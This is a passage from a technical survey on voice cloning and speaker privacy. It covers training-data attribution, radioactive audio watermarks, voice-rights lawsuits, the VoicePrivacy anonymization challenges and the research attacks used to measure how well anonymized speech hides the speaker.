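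The music methods would need changes for speech. A model's error on a spoken sentence depends on the words, rhythm and microphone as well as the voice, so the clips ranked most influential may be of other people reading similar sentences. Generating many different sentences in the same voice and adding up each training speaker's influence across them could reduce this problem. In models with separate parts, it might also help to look only at the acoustic decoder, where Cai and colleagues found most of the information about speakers.

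### Records of how the data came about

Some training data is synthetic, such as the children's speech that researchers cloned with OmniVoice. If a company trains a new model on cloned speech, the dataset has no recordings of the person whose voice was cloned. Training the model without the cloned clips could show that they caused a generated voice, but not whose voice they copied.

In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (October 2026), Chang and Zhu describe a chain in which a source produces a training item, the item enters a dataset, the dataset trains a model, and the model shows some behavior. They argued that attribution can't be tested without records of these steps. In their counterexample, a source z generates a training item in one history, while in another a different source generates the identical item and somebody later labels it z. The stored item, dataset, model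 and behavior are the same in both histories, so no attribution method can determine which is true.

One team audited its own pipeline, which makes synthetic Japanese conversations about patient handovers between carers. All 113 clips in a sample, about an hour and a half of audio, had matching transcripts and notes, and the team could trace two later training runs to exactly 182 clips. But it couldn't trace the clips back to the exact tools that had made them, because the recorded model names could refer to different versions over time, the clips lacked a record of the speech system and code used, and one checking prompt had no version number.

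The audit covers a small private project, but the counterexample doesn't depend on it. For a voice product, it would help to record who spoke in each recording, which system generated or altered it, and which models were trained on it. These records make attribution possible, but someone still has to measure the effect.

### Why a resemblance doesn't identify a source

An investigator without the developer's records might search for the training speaker whose voice is closest to the generated one, but this can produce false matches. If the investigator compares one generated voice with 10,000 training speakers, using a threshold at which 0.1% of comparisons between different people match by mistake, the expected number of false matches is 10,000 × 0.001, or ten.

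If the real source is among the 10,000 and the comparison finds the right person 90% of the time, the list will have about 11 names, each with roughly an 8% chance of being the source. If the source isn't in the collection, the list will still have about ten names. Reducing the expected number of false matches to 0.1 requires a false-match rate of one in 100,000. A threshold that strict would also miss more genuine sources, especially since the search compares synthetic speech with real recordings.

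The top-ranked speaker isn't necessarily a source of the voice either. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that even an unrelated voice usually has a very close match in a large enough group of speakers.

Chance matches can also mislead when nobody runs a search. Millions of people hear a popular product's voice, and some will notice that it sounds like somebody they know. If one voice in 1,000 is close enough to match, about 100 out of 100,000 professional speakers will match by chance, and those are the people likely to complain. An expert's similarity score then mostly confirms the resemblance that prompted the complaint, so it adds much less evidence than a match with someone already suspected of being the source for other reasons.

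### Marking recordings before anyone trains on them

An owner can avoid the search problem by hiding a watermark in the recordings, a pattern that a detector can find but a listener shouldn't notice. If a model trained on the recordings reproduces the pattern, the owner can detect it in the model's output without access to the model itself. Researchers call a watermark that carries over in this way radioactive.

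Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking*, put a watermark in the frequencies of the speech and repeated it along the whole recording, so that cutting or stretching the audio doesn't destroy it. While training their system, they simulated steps that most cloning tools share, such as rescaling the sound and rebuilding the waveform. The watermark worked against several cloning methods, including public tools such as PaddleSpeech and so-vits-svc.

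The most thorough recent experiments are by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaMark*. Their method has four steps:

1. An encoder turns the recording into 25 lists of 768 numbers for each second, which represent features such as speech sounds, rhythm and timbre.
2. A small network turns the owner's 32-bit message into a direction, and the system shifts every list slightly in that direction.
3. Another network turns the shifted lists back into audio.
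4. To check a suspect clip, the detector encodes it, averages the lists over time and reads the message. The speech changes from moment to moment but the shift stays the same, so it stands out in the average.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 2,500 marked clips and had each generate 100 new clips. The detector then had to distinguish those clips from the output of models that had never trained on marked data. Random guessing would score 50% on both measures in the table.

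| Fine-tuned model | Correct decisions (VCTK / LibriSpeech) | Message bits recovered (VCTK / LibriSpeech) |
|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 99.0% / 99.5% | 92.1% / 86.6% |
| SemanticVocoder | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 96.5% |
| AudioLDM2 | 98.0% / 94.5% | 81.1% / 82.4% |
| AudioLDM2, small add-on trained instead (LoRA) | 91.5% / 84.5% | 70.3% / 73.7% |

An earlier radioactive watermark, AudioMarkNet, got 100% on YourTTS but did no better than guessing on the other two models.

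The SemanticVocoder result is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues also use that vocoder to embed the mark. AudioLDM2 is a general sound generator, so YourTTS is the only voice-cloning model in the table. The mark also transferred less well to Spark-TTS, which, like CosyVoice2, turns speech into discrete tokens. Even with a stronger mark, the detector recovered only 74.4% of the bits.

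The number of bits in a message matters when many people register marks. Suppose 10,000 owners each have a random 32-bit message, and an investigator compares the message in one clip with all of them.

| Matching bits out of 32 | Chance that an unrelated owner matches this well | Expected false matches among 10,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (about the Spark-TTS average) | 0.35% | 35 |
| 26 (about the AudioLDM2 average) | 0.027% | 2.7 |
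| 29 (about the YourTTS average on VCTK) | 0.00013% | 0.01 |

A mark can identify one owner among thousands only if it is well preserved, while a voice comparison can't do so at all.

For a single voice actor, the largest gap in these experiments is that every clip in the fine-tuning data was watermarked, whereas an actor might be the only one of 50 speakers with a watermark. When Li and colleagues reduced the number of marked clips to 100, detection on AudioLDM2 fell to 79.5%, but they didn't mix in unmarked speech. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) varied the share of marked samples in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* and found that some inaudible watermarks noticeably shifted a model's output. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) reports that faint echoes in the training audio survive in models of instrument sounds.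 Neither study shows what would happen to one marked voice among many unmarked ones.

A mark that appeared whenever the model spoke, in any voice, would show that the developer had used the actor's recordings, but not that a particular voice came from them. A mark also can't protect recordings that are already public.

### What the court cases turn on

The evidence of origin in *Lehrman v. Lovo* is mostly documentary. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the voice-generation company Lovo in federal court in New York in 2024. They allege that people working for Lovo paid them for recordings through the freelance site Fiverr and assured them that the use would be limited, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names. Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the laws the actors cited didn't cover their allegations.

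In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken let the main contract, consumer-protection and New York right-of-publicity claims proceed, along with a narrow copyright claim about Sage's original recordings. He dismissed the trademark claims and the copyright claims over training and the cloned voices. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling didn't decide where the voices came from. But if the messages and payments are verified, the actors have a high prior probability of being the source, and a voice comparison would only need to confirm it.

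David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in California over the male voice in the podcasts that its NotebookLM tool generates. According to a *Washington Post* report from February 2026, his complaint cites a forensic firm whose software gave a confidence of 53% to 60% that his voice had been used in training. Google said the voice came from a professional actor it had paid. Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that the judge overruled Google's demurrer in October. A demurrer is a request to throw out a complaint because it would fail even if its facts were true. The case can continue, but Greene still has to prove his account.

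The forensic score is weak evidence. Read as a probability, it is little better than even odds. If it is a number on the software's own scale, it needs a baseline, such as the scores of a few hundred male radio hosts with similar accents and of the actor Google hired. If many of them scored as high as Greene, the score would be almost no evidence that his recordings were used.

Google is in a much better position to settle whether the voice came from Greene or the actor, since it should have the actor's contract, the studio sessions and the records that connect them to the finished voice. A membership test wouldn't settle this, because Google might have trained an underlying model on Greene's broadcasts and still have created the voice from the actor's sessions. In that case, leaving out Greene's recordings might not have changed the voice.

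Greene might not need to prove that Google trained on his recordings. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court applying California law held that a company can be liable for deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice in an advertisement, even though the recording was of another singer. In such a claim, evidence that a company meant to copy someone matters more than the training data.

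OpenAI faced a similar accusation in 2024, when Scarlett Johansson said ChatGPT's "Sky" voice sounded like hers. She had earlier turned down the company's request to license her voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said another actress had recorded it in her natural voice. If that is right, no test of the training data would find Johansson, but the earlier request would still matter to a court deciding whether the resemblance was deliberate.

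Other lawsuits are about training itself. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that Google and Meta had asked federal judges to dismiss cases by book narrators and others, who allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems. These plaintiffs have to show that their recordings were in the training data, whether or not any product sounds like them. The best evidence would be a list of the files in the dataset, and a membership test could help persuade a judge to order the company to hand over that list.

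## How the VoicePrivacy challenges score speaker anonymization

People who hold voice recordings can change the speakers' voices before sharing the recordings or training a model on them, whereas membership tests and lawsuits come after a company has used someone's recordings. A call center, for example, might want an outside company to find angry customers in its calls without learning who they are. European data protection law covers voice recordings, which also reveal information about age, health and ethnic origin.

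Since 2020, researchers have compared speaker anonymization methods in the VoicePrivacy Challenge contests. The contests measure whether an attacker can work out who is speaking in an altered recording, not whether a synthesis model leaks its own training speakers. An anonymizer could get a perfect score and still reproduce the voices of speakers in its training data.

### One recording through an anonymizer

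Suppose a patient leaves the voice message "see you at the clinic on Tuesday". Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), who organized the 2024 edition, describe a typical system called B1. It is one of the baselines, the example systems that the organizers give entrants to beat. B1 works as follows:

1. A network that learned to recognize speech sounds turns each short stretch of the message into 256 numbers, which represent what the patient is saying.
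2. A pitch tracker records how the voice rises and falls.
3. A speaker encoder computes an embedding of the patient's voice, with 512 numbers.
4. The system replaces this embedding. It searches a pool of other people's embeddings for the 200 that are least like the patient's, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
5. A synthesis network combines the speech sounds, the original pitch and the new embedding into a new recording.

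The anonymized speech has the same words and much the same intonation, but in the voice of a pseudo-speaker. This is voice conversion, so a cloning tool can do it too. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) uses XTTS-v2 for anonymization without retraining it.

Replacing the embedding isn't enough, because the patient's identity can also get through in steps 1 and 2. B1's EER in 2024 was 6.08%, barely above the 4.59% for unaltered recordings. Other systems let less of it through. Baseline B5 replaces the numbers for each stretch of speech with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which removes fine detail about the voice. Baseline B3 reduces the speech to a phonetic transcription and multiplies the pitch and loudness of each speech sound by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. The most drastic systems transcribe the message with a speech recognizer and read it out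 with a text-to-speech model, so that only the words get through.

### Where the replacement voice comes from

The replacement voice often belongs to a real person, or to several:

| System | Replacement voice |
|---|---|
| B1 | Average of 100 real audiobook readers |
| B3 | Artificial embedding from a generator network, at a cosine distance of more than 0.3 from the source speaker |
| B5 | One of the 247 real people in the synthesis network's training data |
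| Several 2024 entries | A random real person from VCTK |
| A 2024 entry from Johns Hopkins University | A random real person from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews |

An average of 100 voices is unlikely to sound like any one of them. But B5 chooses a single training speaker by row number, as a text-to-speech system with a table of voices does. The patient's message then comes out in the voice of an audiobook reader, who may not have agreed to this. The rules allow the pseudo-speaker to be an artificial voice but don't require it.

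B3 checks that the new voice is unlike the patient's. It doesn't appear to check that the new voice is unlike the voices in the generator's training data, as the nearest-speaker check from the section on invented voices would. Neither check affects a system's rank in the challenge.

Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Features*, avoided the problem by using no replacement voice. They trained a network to produce any sound from which a speech recognizer would extract the same content as from the original. The output sounds robotic. Software that predicts listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 gave it an average of 1.63, compared with 4.11 for the originals. This might be good enough if only machines will process the recordings, but not if people will listen to them.

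### The attacker

The organizers describe the test as a game between a user and an attacker. The user shares anonymized recordings, called trial utterances. The attacker has other recordings of known people, called enrollment utterances, and tries to determine which of them spoke each trial utterance. In the patient's case, the attacker might have a podcast in which the patient appears under their real name.

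The 2024 English test had 1,496 trial utterances from 40 audiobook readers and 438 enrollment utterances from 29 of them. The attacker averaged each enrolled person's embeddings and compared the result with the embeddings of trial utterances. This gave 997 pairs from the same person and 20,653 pairs from different people of the same gender. The organizers computed the EER separately for women and men and averaged the two.

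The challenges have used three kinds of attacker:

- The ignorant attacker doesn't know that the user has altered the recordings, and compares them with unaltered enrollment utterances.
- The lazy-informed attacker first runs the enrollment utterances through the same anonymizer, but uses a verification model that has only trained on ordinary speech.
- The semi-informed attacker does this too, and also trains the verification model on anonymized speech. In 2024, the training set had about 104,000 utterances from 921 people.

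Training on anonymized speech helps because the data contains the same person in many replacement voices. The model learns to ignore the replacement voice and rely on whatever anonymization leaves unchanged, such as rhythm or pitch.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, give figures for four systems that anonymize speech while the user is talking, all under the 2024 rules:

| System | EER, lazy-informed attacker | EER, semi-informed attacker |
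|---|---|---|
| DarkStream | 47.26% | 21.83% |
| TVTSyn | 47.55% | 14.57% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon | 47.19% | 15.92% |
| LiveAnon | 48.75% | 32.28% |

All four systems look nearly perfect and nearly identical against the lazy-informed attacker. Against the semi-informed attacker, none has an EER close to 50%, and LiveAnon's is more than twice TVTSyn's.

The strength of the semi-informed attacker depends on its training data, which entrants anonymize with their own systems. In 2024, one team anonymized this data differently from the test recordings. Tomashenko and colleagues warned that such a mismatch can weaken the attacker and so inflate the EER.

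Since 2024, the system must also choose the pseudo-speaker for each recording without using information from the others. In the 2020 and 2022 editions, all of a person's test recordings got the same pseudo-speaker. This helps listeners follow who is talking in a conversation, but anyone who identifies the speaker of one recording has also identified the speaker of the rest. A system may still give everybody the same pseudo-speaker, as LiveAnon does with a three-second clip from one VCTK speaker.

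### Scoring what survives

An anonymizer that replaced every recording with silence would be perfectly private and useless, so the challenges also measure what survives. The measure for words is the word error rate:

WER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a speech recognizer transcribes the patient's message as "see you at a clinic Tuesday", it has substituted one word and missed another, so the WER is 2/7, or about 29%. The WER can exceed 100% because added words also count as errors.

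Since 2024, the challenges have scored emotion by unweighted average recall (UAR). A classifier sorts recordings into anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. The UAR is the share of each emotion's recordings that it labels correctly, averaged over the four emotions. A classifier that always answers "neutral" gets 100% for one emotion and 0% for the other three, so its UAR is 25%, the same as random guessing.

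The organizers set minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They rank the systems that reach each minimum by WER and, separately, by UAR, without combining privacy and usefulness into one number. A system with an EER of 35% is ranked in the first three categories and gets no extra credit for exceeding their minimums. A hospital that needs strong privacy and a company that needs accurate transcripts can therefore look at different rankings. A small change in the EER can also move a system into another category, which matters if the EER is uncertain.

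### The first two editions

In 2020, the task was to hide the speaker while keeping the speech intelligible and natural. On unaltered recordings, the attacker's EER was 3.29%. Against the ignorant attacker, the EER of the anonymization systems ranged from 22.56% to 53.37%, where anything above 50% means the attacker did slightly worse than guessing. The EER fell for every system once the attacker also anonymized the enrollment speech. Testing only against the ignorant attacker would therefore have overestimated the protection, since an attacker needed only a copy of the software to do better.

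The 2022 edition dropped the two weaker attackers and ranked systems only against the semi-informed one. It also introduced the ranking by minimum EERs, set that year at 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. A new rule required entrants to preserve intonation, the melody of speech, by keeping the correlation between the original and anonymized pitch above 0.3, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly.

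That requirement conflicts somewhat with privacy, because the way a person's pitch moves also helps identify them. The organizers replaced pitch correlation in 2024 because they did not consider it informative or reliable enough.

The word error rates of the 2022 and 2024 editions aren't comparable either, because the 2022 speech recognizer was trained on anonymized speech and could adapt to its distortions, while the 2024 one was trained only on ordinary speech. The 2024 setup is closer to what happens when someone gives an anonymized recording to an existing transcription service.

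### 2024: keeping the emotion

The 2024 edition required entrants to preserve emotion instead of intonation. Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. Of these, 28 reached an EER of at least 10%, 21 reached 20%, 15 reached 30% and six reached 40%. Four of those six met all the other requirements.

| System (2024) | EER | WER | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 4.59% | 1.85% | 71.10% |
| Johns Hopkins, voice conversion | 6.94% | 3.05% | 56.67% |
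| B5 | 34.34% | 4.37% | 38.20% |
| Nanjing, blended voices | 34.52% | 2.37% | 60.97% |
| Northwestern Polytechnical and Nanyang, neural codec (broke a rule) | 40.36% | 3.22% | 60.80% |
| Johns Hopkins, random mix of two methods | 41.28% | 3.20% | 47.10% |
| Johns Hopkins, transcription and text-to-speech | 49.53% | 3.75% | 30.59% |

The last system has nearly perfect privacy and preserves the words well, but its UAR is only a little above chance. The classifier recognized almost none of the sad recordings. This is unsurprising, because the text-to-speech model receives only the transcript, which doesn't record how the speaker sounded. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* also describes this approach as near-perfect anonymization that doesn't preserve emotion.

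The blended-voices system, led by a team at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, replaces the features of the recording with a random blend of four other speakers' features, and adds features from a network that recognizes emotion. Its EER was almost the same as B5's, but its word error rate was about half as high and its UAR was far higher. A better method can therefore improve privacy or the preservation of emotion without sacrificing the other. The neural codec system scored still better, but its EER is probably too high because its team, unlike the others, prepared the attacker's training data differently.

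The random mix's overall EER of 41.28% can be misleading, because some recordings may have little protection. For each recording, the system chose at random between transcription and voice conversion. Its UAR is about 37% of the way from the conversion system's to the transcription system's, which suggests that it transcribed roughly four in ten recordings. The rest went through voice conversion, which had an EER of only 6.94% when the team entered it alone. An attacker who has the system can run the enrollment utterances through voice conversion only. If the attacker can also tell which trial utterances were converted, those recordings have little protection. The standard attacker trained a single model on the mixture and didn't try this. Stronger attackers did much better against this system and the other leading ones in the separate Attacker Challenge, which the next section covers.

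Averages can also hide differences between groups. One 2024 system had an EER of 34.13% for women but only 20.26% for men. The unaltered recordings had a similar imbalance, with 8.76% for women and 0.42% for men, so the men's voices were easier to recognize even before anonymization.

### 2026: a stronger attacker

The fourth edition began in March 2026, with a submission deadline of 30 June and a workshop alongside the Interspeech conference in Sydney. It has two tracks. Track 1 continues the English test, and Track 2 requires a single system that works in English, French, German and Spanish.

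The main change is the attacker. In 2024, the verification model started from scratch on each system's anonymized speech. In 2026, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, give the attacker a head start in three stages:

1. They begin with WavLM, which had already learned from 94,000 hours of speech.
2. They attach a speaker encoder and train the two together on about 9,000 hours of converted speech, in which seven voice-conversion systems had changed the voices of 1,172 audiobook readers into those of people from VoxCeleb.
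3. They fine-tune the result on speech from the anonymizer that they want to test.

The converted speech comes from the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge, a 2024 contest in which teams had to decide whether two converted recordings came from the same source speaker. Most anonymizers use some form of voice conversion, so the attacker has already trained extensively on recognizing people through a replacement voice before it is applied to a new anonymizer.

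The baselines from 2024 did much worse under the new rules:

| System | 2024 EER | 2026 EER, March | 2026 EER, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 4.59% | 3.91% | 3.41% |
| B2 (signal processing only) | 4.52% | 4.71% | 3.72% |
| B3 | 27.32% | 16.85% | 14.24% |
| B4 (neural codec) | 30.27% | 14.33% | 11.13% |
| B5 | 34.34% | 21.28% | 17.05% |

Schneider and colleagues report the corrected figures, which the final ranking uses. They explain that the organizers fixed a bug in how the software normalized speaker embeddings and changed the list of Track 1 trials again. B5 was in the 30% category in 2024, in the 20% category under the March figures, and in the 10% category after the correction. Schneider's entry fell from 11.43% to 8.92%, below the minimum for the lowest category.

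### How much of the drop is due to the attacker?

The organizers changed the trials as well as the attacker, so the drop in B5's EER from 34.34% to 21.28% doesn't measure how much stronger the new attacker is, even though the anonymizers are the same. The 2024 test compared only speakers of the same gender. The 2026 test adds mixed-gender pairs, on the grounds that an attacker doesn't know whether the anonymizer has changed the speaker's apparent gender. This raises the number of different-speaker pairs from 20,653 to 40,807, about half of them mixed-gender.

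Mixed pairs are easier to reject if any trace of gender survives, and this lowers the EER even if the attacker hasn't improved. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose the similarity scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for pairs from the same person and one for pairs from different people of the same gender. An EER of 34.34% means that the centers of the curves are 0.81 standard deviations apart. Now suppose the attacker never mistakes a woman for a man. The table shows what happens as the attacker lowers the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the center of the different-speaker curve:

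| Threshold | True matches missed | False matches, same-gender pairs | False matches, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 34.3% | 34.3% | 17.4% |
| 0.20 | 27.2% | 42.1% | 21.3% |
| 0.085 | 23.6% | 46.6% | 23.6% |

The error rates now meet at 23.6%. In this extreme case, the new trials alone would account for nearly 11 of the 13 points by which B5's EER fell. At the other extreme, if the anonymizer removed every trace of gender, mixed-gender pairs would be no easier than the others and the new trials would not affect the EER. B5 probably falls somewhere in between. Running the 2024 attacker on the 2026 trials would separate the effect of the new trials from that of the new attacker.

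The same problem affects LiveAnon. Its EER is 32.28% under the 2024 rules and 17.99% under the 2026 rules, while its WER and UAR hardly change. Kim's team warn against comparing the two EERs directly, because the 2026 attacker is stronger. They also ran B5 themselves and got 18.55%. The three EERs for B5 under the 2026 rules span about four points, so a difference of a point or two between systems in different papers means little.

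Comparisons within a single edition are more reliable, but the ranking can still change from one edition to the next. B4 had a higher EER than B3 in 2024 and a lower one in 2026. A stronger attacker doesn't reduce every system's EER by the same amount, because some systems leave traces that the old attacker couldn't use.

### Privacy that destroys the words

Schneider and colleagues' best system has a WER of 2.59% after the correction, compared with 1.84% for unaltered recordings and 4.53% for B5. Its UAR is 43.20%. They note that the WER may make their system look better than it is, because they trained it to match the features of wav2vec2, a network from the same family as the one the challenge uses to measure WER. Another recognizer might make more errors on their recordings.

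They also tried to improve privacy by training the anonymizer to fool a second network that identifies speakers. This is a common approach, but here it ruined the speech. With a list of 2,048 entries for the speech features, it raised the EER from 12.03% to 19.48% and the WER from 11.37% to 105.49%. The speech was unintelligible, yet the attacker still did far better than guessing, so making the words unrecognizable does not reliably hide who is speaking. A smaller weight on the second network might have worked better, though even in their mildest setting, which used a different list of entries, the WER was 62.53%.

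### Four languages

Track 2 tests whether anonymization also works outside English, the only language most earlier research had covered. The privacy test uses audiobook readers in each of the four languages. The organizers fine-tune a separate attacker for each language and average the EERs, weighting each language equally. For emotion, they use 994 recordings from four smaller collections, one per language.

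| System (Track 2 evaluation set) | EER | WER | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 5.54% | 5.71% | 78.90% |
| BM1 (speech features and original pitch) | 2.37% | 10.00% | 32.40% |
| BM2 (transcription and original rhythm, pitch and loudness) | 11.81% | 30.99% | 29.04% |
| BM3 (transcription only) | 40.54% | 21.97% | 24.84% |

By this measure, BM1 made privacy worse, since the attacker did better on its output than on the unaltered recordings. This may be because the attacker had earlier been trained on converted speech, which is more like BM1's output than like ordinary recordings.

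BM3 has by far the highest EER, but it preserves words and emotion poorly. Its WER of 21.97% means more than one error for every five words, and its UAR of 24.84% is about what a classifier would get by guessing among four emotions. Someone who needs only the words could share a transcript instead of the anonymized speech.

BM2 and BM3 differ only in that BM2 passes the speaker's rhythm, pitch and loudness to the synthesis network, while in BM3 the network generates its own. Removing this information raised the EER from 11.81% to 40.54%. Both systems discard the original speaker embedding, so most of the information the attacker used against BM2 must have come from how the person spoke.

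The average of 40.54% hides a large difference between the languages:

| BM3 | French | Spanish | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EER | 46.53% | 45.66% | 47.26% | 22.69% |
| WER | 22.47% | 16.34% | 31.34% | 13.61% |

A system that passes on only the words should hide the voice equally well in every language. At least two things could explain why English is the exception. The attacker was trained on converted speech from English audiobooks, so it may be better at English. If so, a better-trained attacker would lower the EERs for the other three languages. Alternatively, the words may help to identify the English readers, which the next section discusses. The EER for English is far below the 49.53% that the Johns Hopkins transcription system got in 2024, although the recordings and the attacker were both different.

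BM3 would qualify for the 40% category because the ranking uses the average EER. An English speaker who chose it on that basis would get an EER of 22.69%, little more than half of 40%. These figures are from March, before the organizers corrected the normalization bug, and the correction may have changed the Track 2 results too.

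## What remains of the original speaker after anonymization

When a system converts a source speaker's recording into a target speaker's voice, the result carries traces of both people. The timbre comes mostly from the target speaker. The source speaker's words remain, usually with their timing and much of their melody, along with any detail of the source voice that the system failed to remove.

Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, measured how much anonymized speech reveals about both the source speaker and the target voice. They converted recordings of 921 audiobook readers, assigning each recording a random choice from 100 target voices, and trained a speaker recognizer on the result. A classifier using the recognizer's embeddings of held-out recordings identified the correct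 target 96% of the time and the correct source about 10% of the time. Random guessing among the 921 readers would identify the source about 0.1% of the time.

### Measuring the source in a single conversion

Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025), in *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, studied one source and one target at a time. For recordings made on everyday devices, the target was a man aged 21 to 49 from southern England, recorded in an office. Each source speaker differed from him in one respect, such as gender, age, accent or recording environment. After converting the source's recordings, the researchers compared three sets of speaker similarities:

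- target with source, which shows how alike the two people were to begin with
- converted speech with source
- converted speech with target

They compared the sets using the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). If each set is a pile of earth spread along the similarity scale, the EMD is the least work needed to reshape one pile into another. If every score in one set is 0.2 higher than in the other, the distance is 0.2. They defined leakage as:

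L = EMD(target–source, converted–target) / EMD(converted–source, converted–target)

L is 1 if the converted speech is no closer to the source than the target's real voice was. The more it resembles the source as well as the target, the smaller the denominator and the larger L.

| How the source differs from the target | L, everyday devices (SPEECON) | L, read sentences (VCTK) |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1.10 | 0.57 |
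| Female instead of male | 6.53 | 1.17 |
| Scottish accent | 3.03 | 1.12 |
| Aged 50 to 56 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Recorded in a car | 2.08 | not tested |
| Northern English accent | 1.82 | 0.82 |
| Midlands accent | 0.77 | 0.99 |

These numbers don't show that women or Scots leak more, because each row comes from one source speaker, and the "Scottish accent" row in each collection is a single Scot. The conversion also seems to have worked badly on the everyday recordings. The distance in the numerator was only 0.07 to 0.19, compared with 0.37 to 0.69 on VCTK, so the converted speech was hardly closer to the target than the source was. When both distances are small, the ratio can become large by chance. Wellington and colleagues also note that their synthesis network was trained on American speakers, which may have affected British voices unevenly.

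One motivating example is a clinic that trains a text-to-speech model on a healthy donor and converts its output into the voice of a patient who is losing the ability to speak. The donor is then both the source speaker and a training speaker, so any trace of the source in the patient's new voice exposes the donor.

### Linking converted recordings to each other

An attacker can link two converted recordings to the same source speaker without knowing what that speaker naturally sounds like. *Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) introduced a simple method of training a speaker recognizer on converted speech, with each clip labeled by its source speaker. On clips from the converter it was trained on, the recognizer reached equal error rates (EERs) between 6.5% and 24.2%, depending on the converter.

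The Source Speaker Tracing Challenge tested this on a larger scale in 2024. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024*, converted audiobook recordings into celebrities' voices with 16 systems, and entrants could train on eight of the systems. Half of the same-source pairs and half of the different-source pairs shared a target voice, so a recognizer that heard only the target voice would have done no better than guessing.

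| Converter in the test | EER, baseline trained on that converter alone | EER, baseline trained on eight converters |
|---|---|---|
| TriAAN-VC | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| AGAIN-VC | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| kNN-VC | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| SIG-VC | 30.5% | 32.9% |
| LVC-VC (not in training) | not tested | 9.5% |
| YourTTS (not in training) | not tested | 22.5% |
| DiffVC (not in training) | not tested | 45.4% |

A recognizer trained only on AGAIN-VC did poorly on the other 15 voice converters, with equal error rates of 36% to 51%. With eight converters in training, the baseline averaged 20.6% across all 16, and the winning team averaged 16.8%. *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (2024) describes the winning approach, which trains the network to group converted clips from the same source speaker and separate clips from different ones. Only eight teams submitted results, and most did little better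 than the baseline.

The winners' equal error rate (EER) was about 20% on both SIG-VC and kNN-VC, the two converters in the training data on which the baseline did worst. kNN-VC replaces each short frame of the source's speech with an average of the most similar frames from the target's recordings. Its output contains none of the source's own sound, so the recognizer must have relied on something else.

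### Timing and pitch

kNN-VC copies the source frame by frame, so it keeps the length of every speech sound. Private kNN-VC, which Franzreb and colleagues used in the experiment with 100 targets, hides some of this information. It blends the source's durations with predicted ones and limits how many target frames it can choose from for each sound. With random targets, the EER was 6.3% for the original kNN-VC, 13.6% for a mild setting of the private version and 19.1% for a strong one. The settings changed both durations and frame choice, so the gain can't be credited to timing alone.

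*Content Leakage in Librispeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (Franzreb, Das et al., 2026) isolated timing better by replacing the audio with a list of speech sounds and their lengths, which contains no timbre or pitch. On unaltered LibriSpeech recordings, a recognizer had an EER of 23.7% with the lengths and 30.4% without them. On EdAcc, a collection of conversations between people with many different accents, the figures were 39.0% and 42.1%. Timing therefore identifies people to some extent, but much less than the full sound of the voice, which gave EERs of 0.4% on LibriSpeech and 6.5% on EdAcc.

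Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, built attacks from a finer measure of duration that takes each speech sound's context into account, because a sound's length depends on its neighbours as well as on the speaker.

Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, compared two speaker encoders trained on anonymized speech, a standard one and one trained to rely on rhythm, accent and speaking style instead of timbre. The second encoder identified speakers more often for six of the seven anonymizers tested, which makes sense if anonymizers mainly change timbre.

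It is less clear how much pitch alone reveals about the speaker. Chandra's team found that the distribution of a person's pitch values helped identify them in unaltered recordings but mostly didn't after anonymization. A distribution ignores the order of the values, so it can't capture a habit such as raising the pitch at the end of each phrase. Comparing baselines BM2 and BM3 doesn't isolate the effect of pitch either, because BM3 drops the speaker's rhythm and loudness as well as the pitch.

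One 2024 challenge entry added pitch smoothing to baseline B5, and its official equal error rate (EER) was 42.75%, up from 34.34% for the baseline. When Chandra's team tested the entry, its EER was 33.2%. The entry had broken a challenge rule, so the original gain may have come from how the entrants prepared the data.

### The choice of replacement voice

The replacement voice can reveal the original speaker. Baseline B1, for example, builds it from the voices in its pool that are least like the original. For two recordings of the same speaker, those voices are nearly the same, so the replacement voices will also be similar. An attacker who has the pool can work out roughly which replacement voice to expect for each suspected speaker.

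*Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization* (Bauer, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on anonymizers that swap speaker embeddings. The attack uses no machine learning, yet it outperformed earlier attacks that rely on training complex speaker recognition models.

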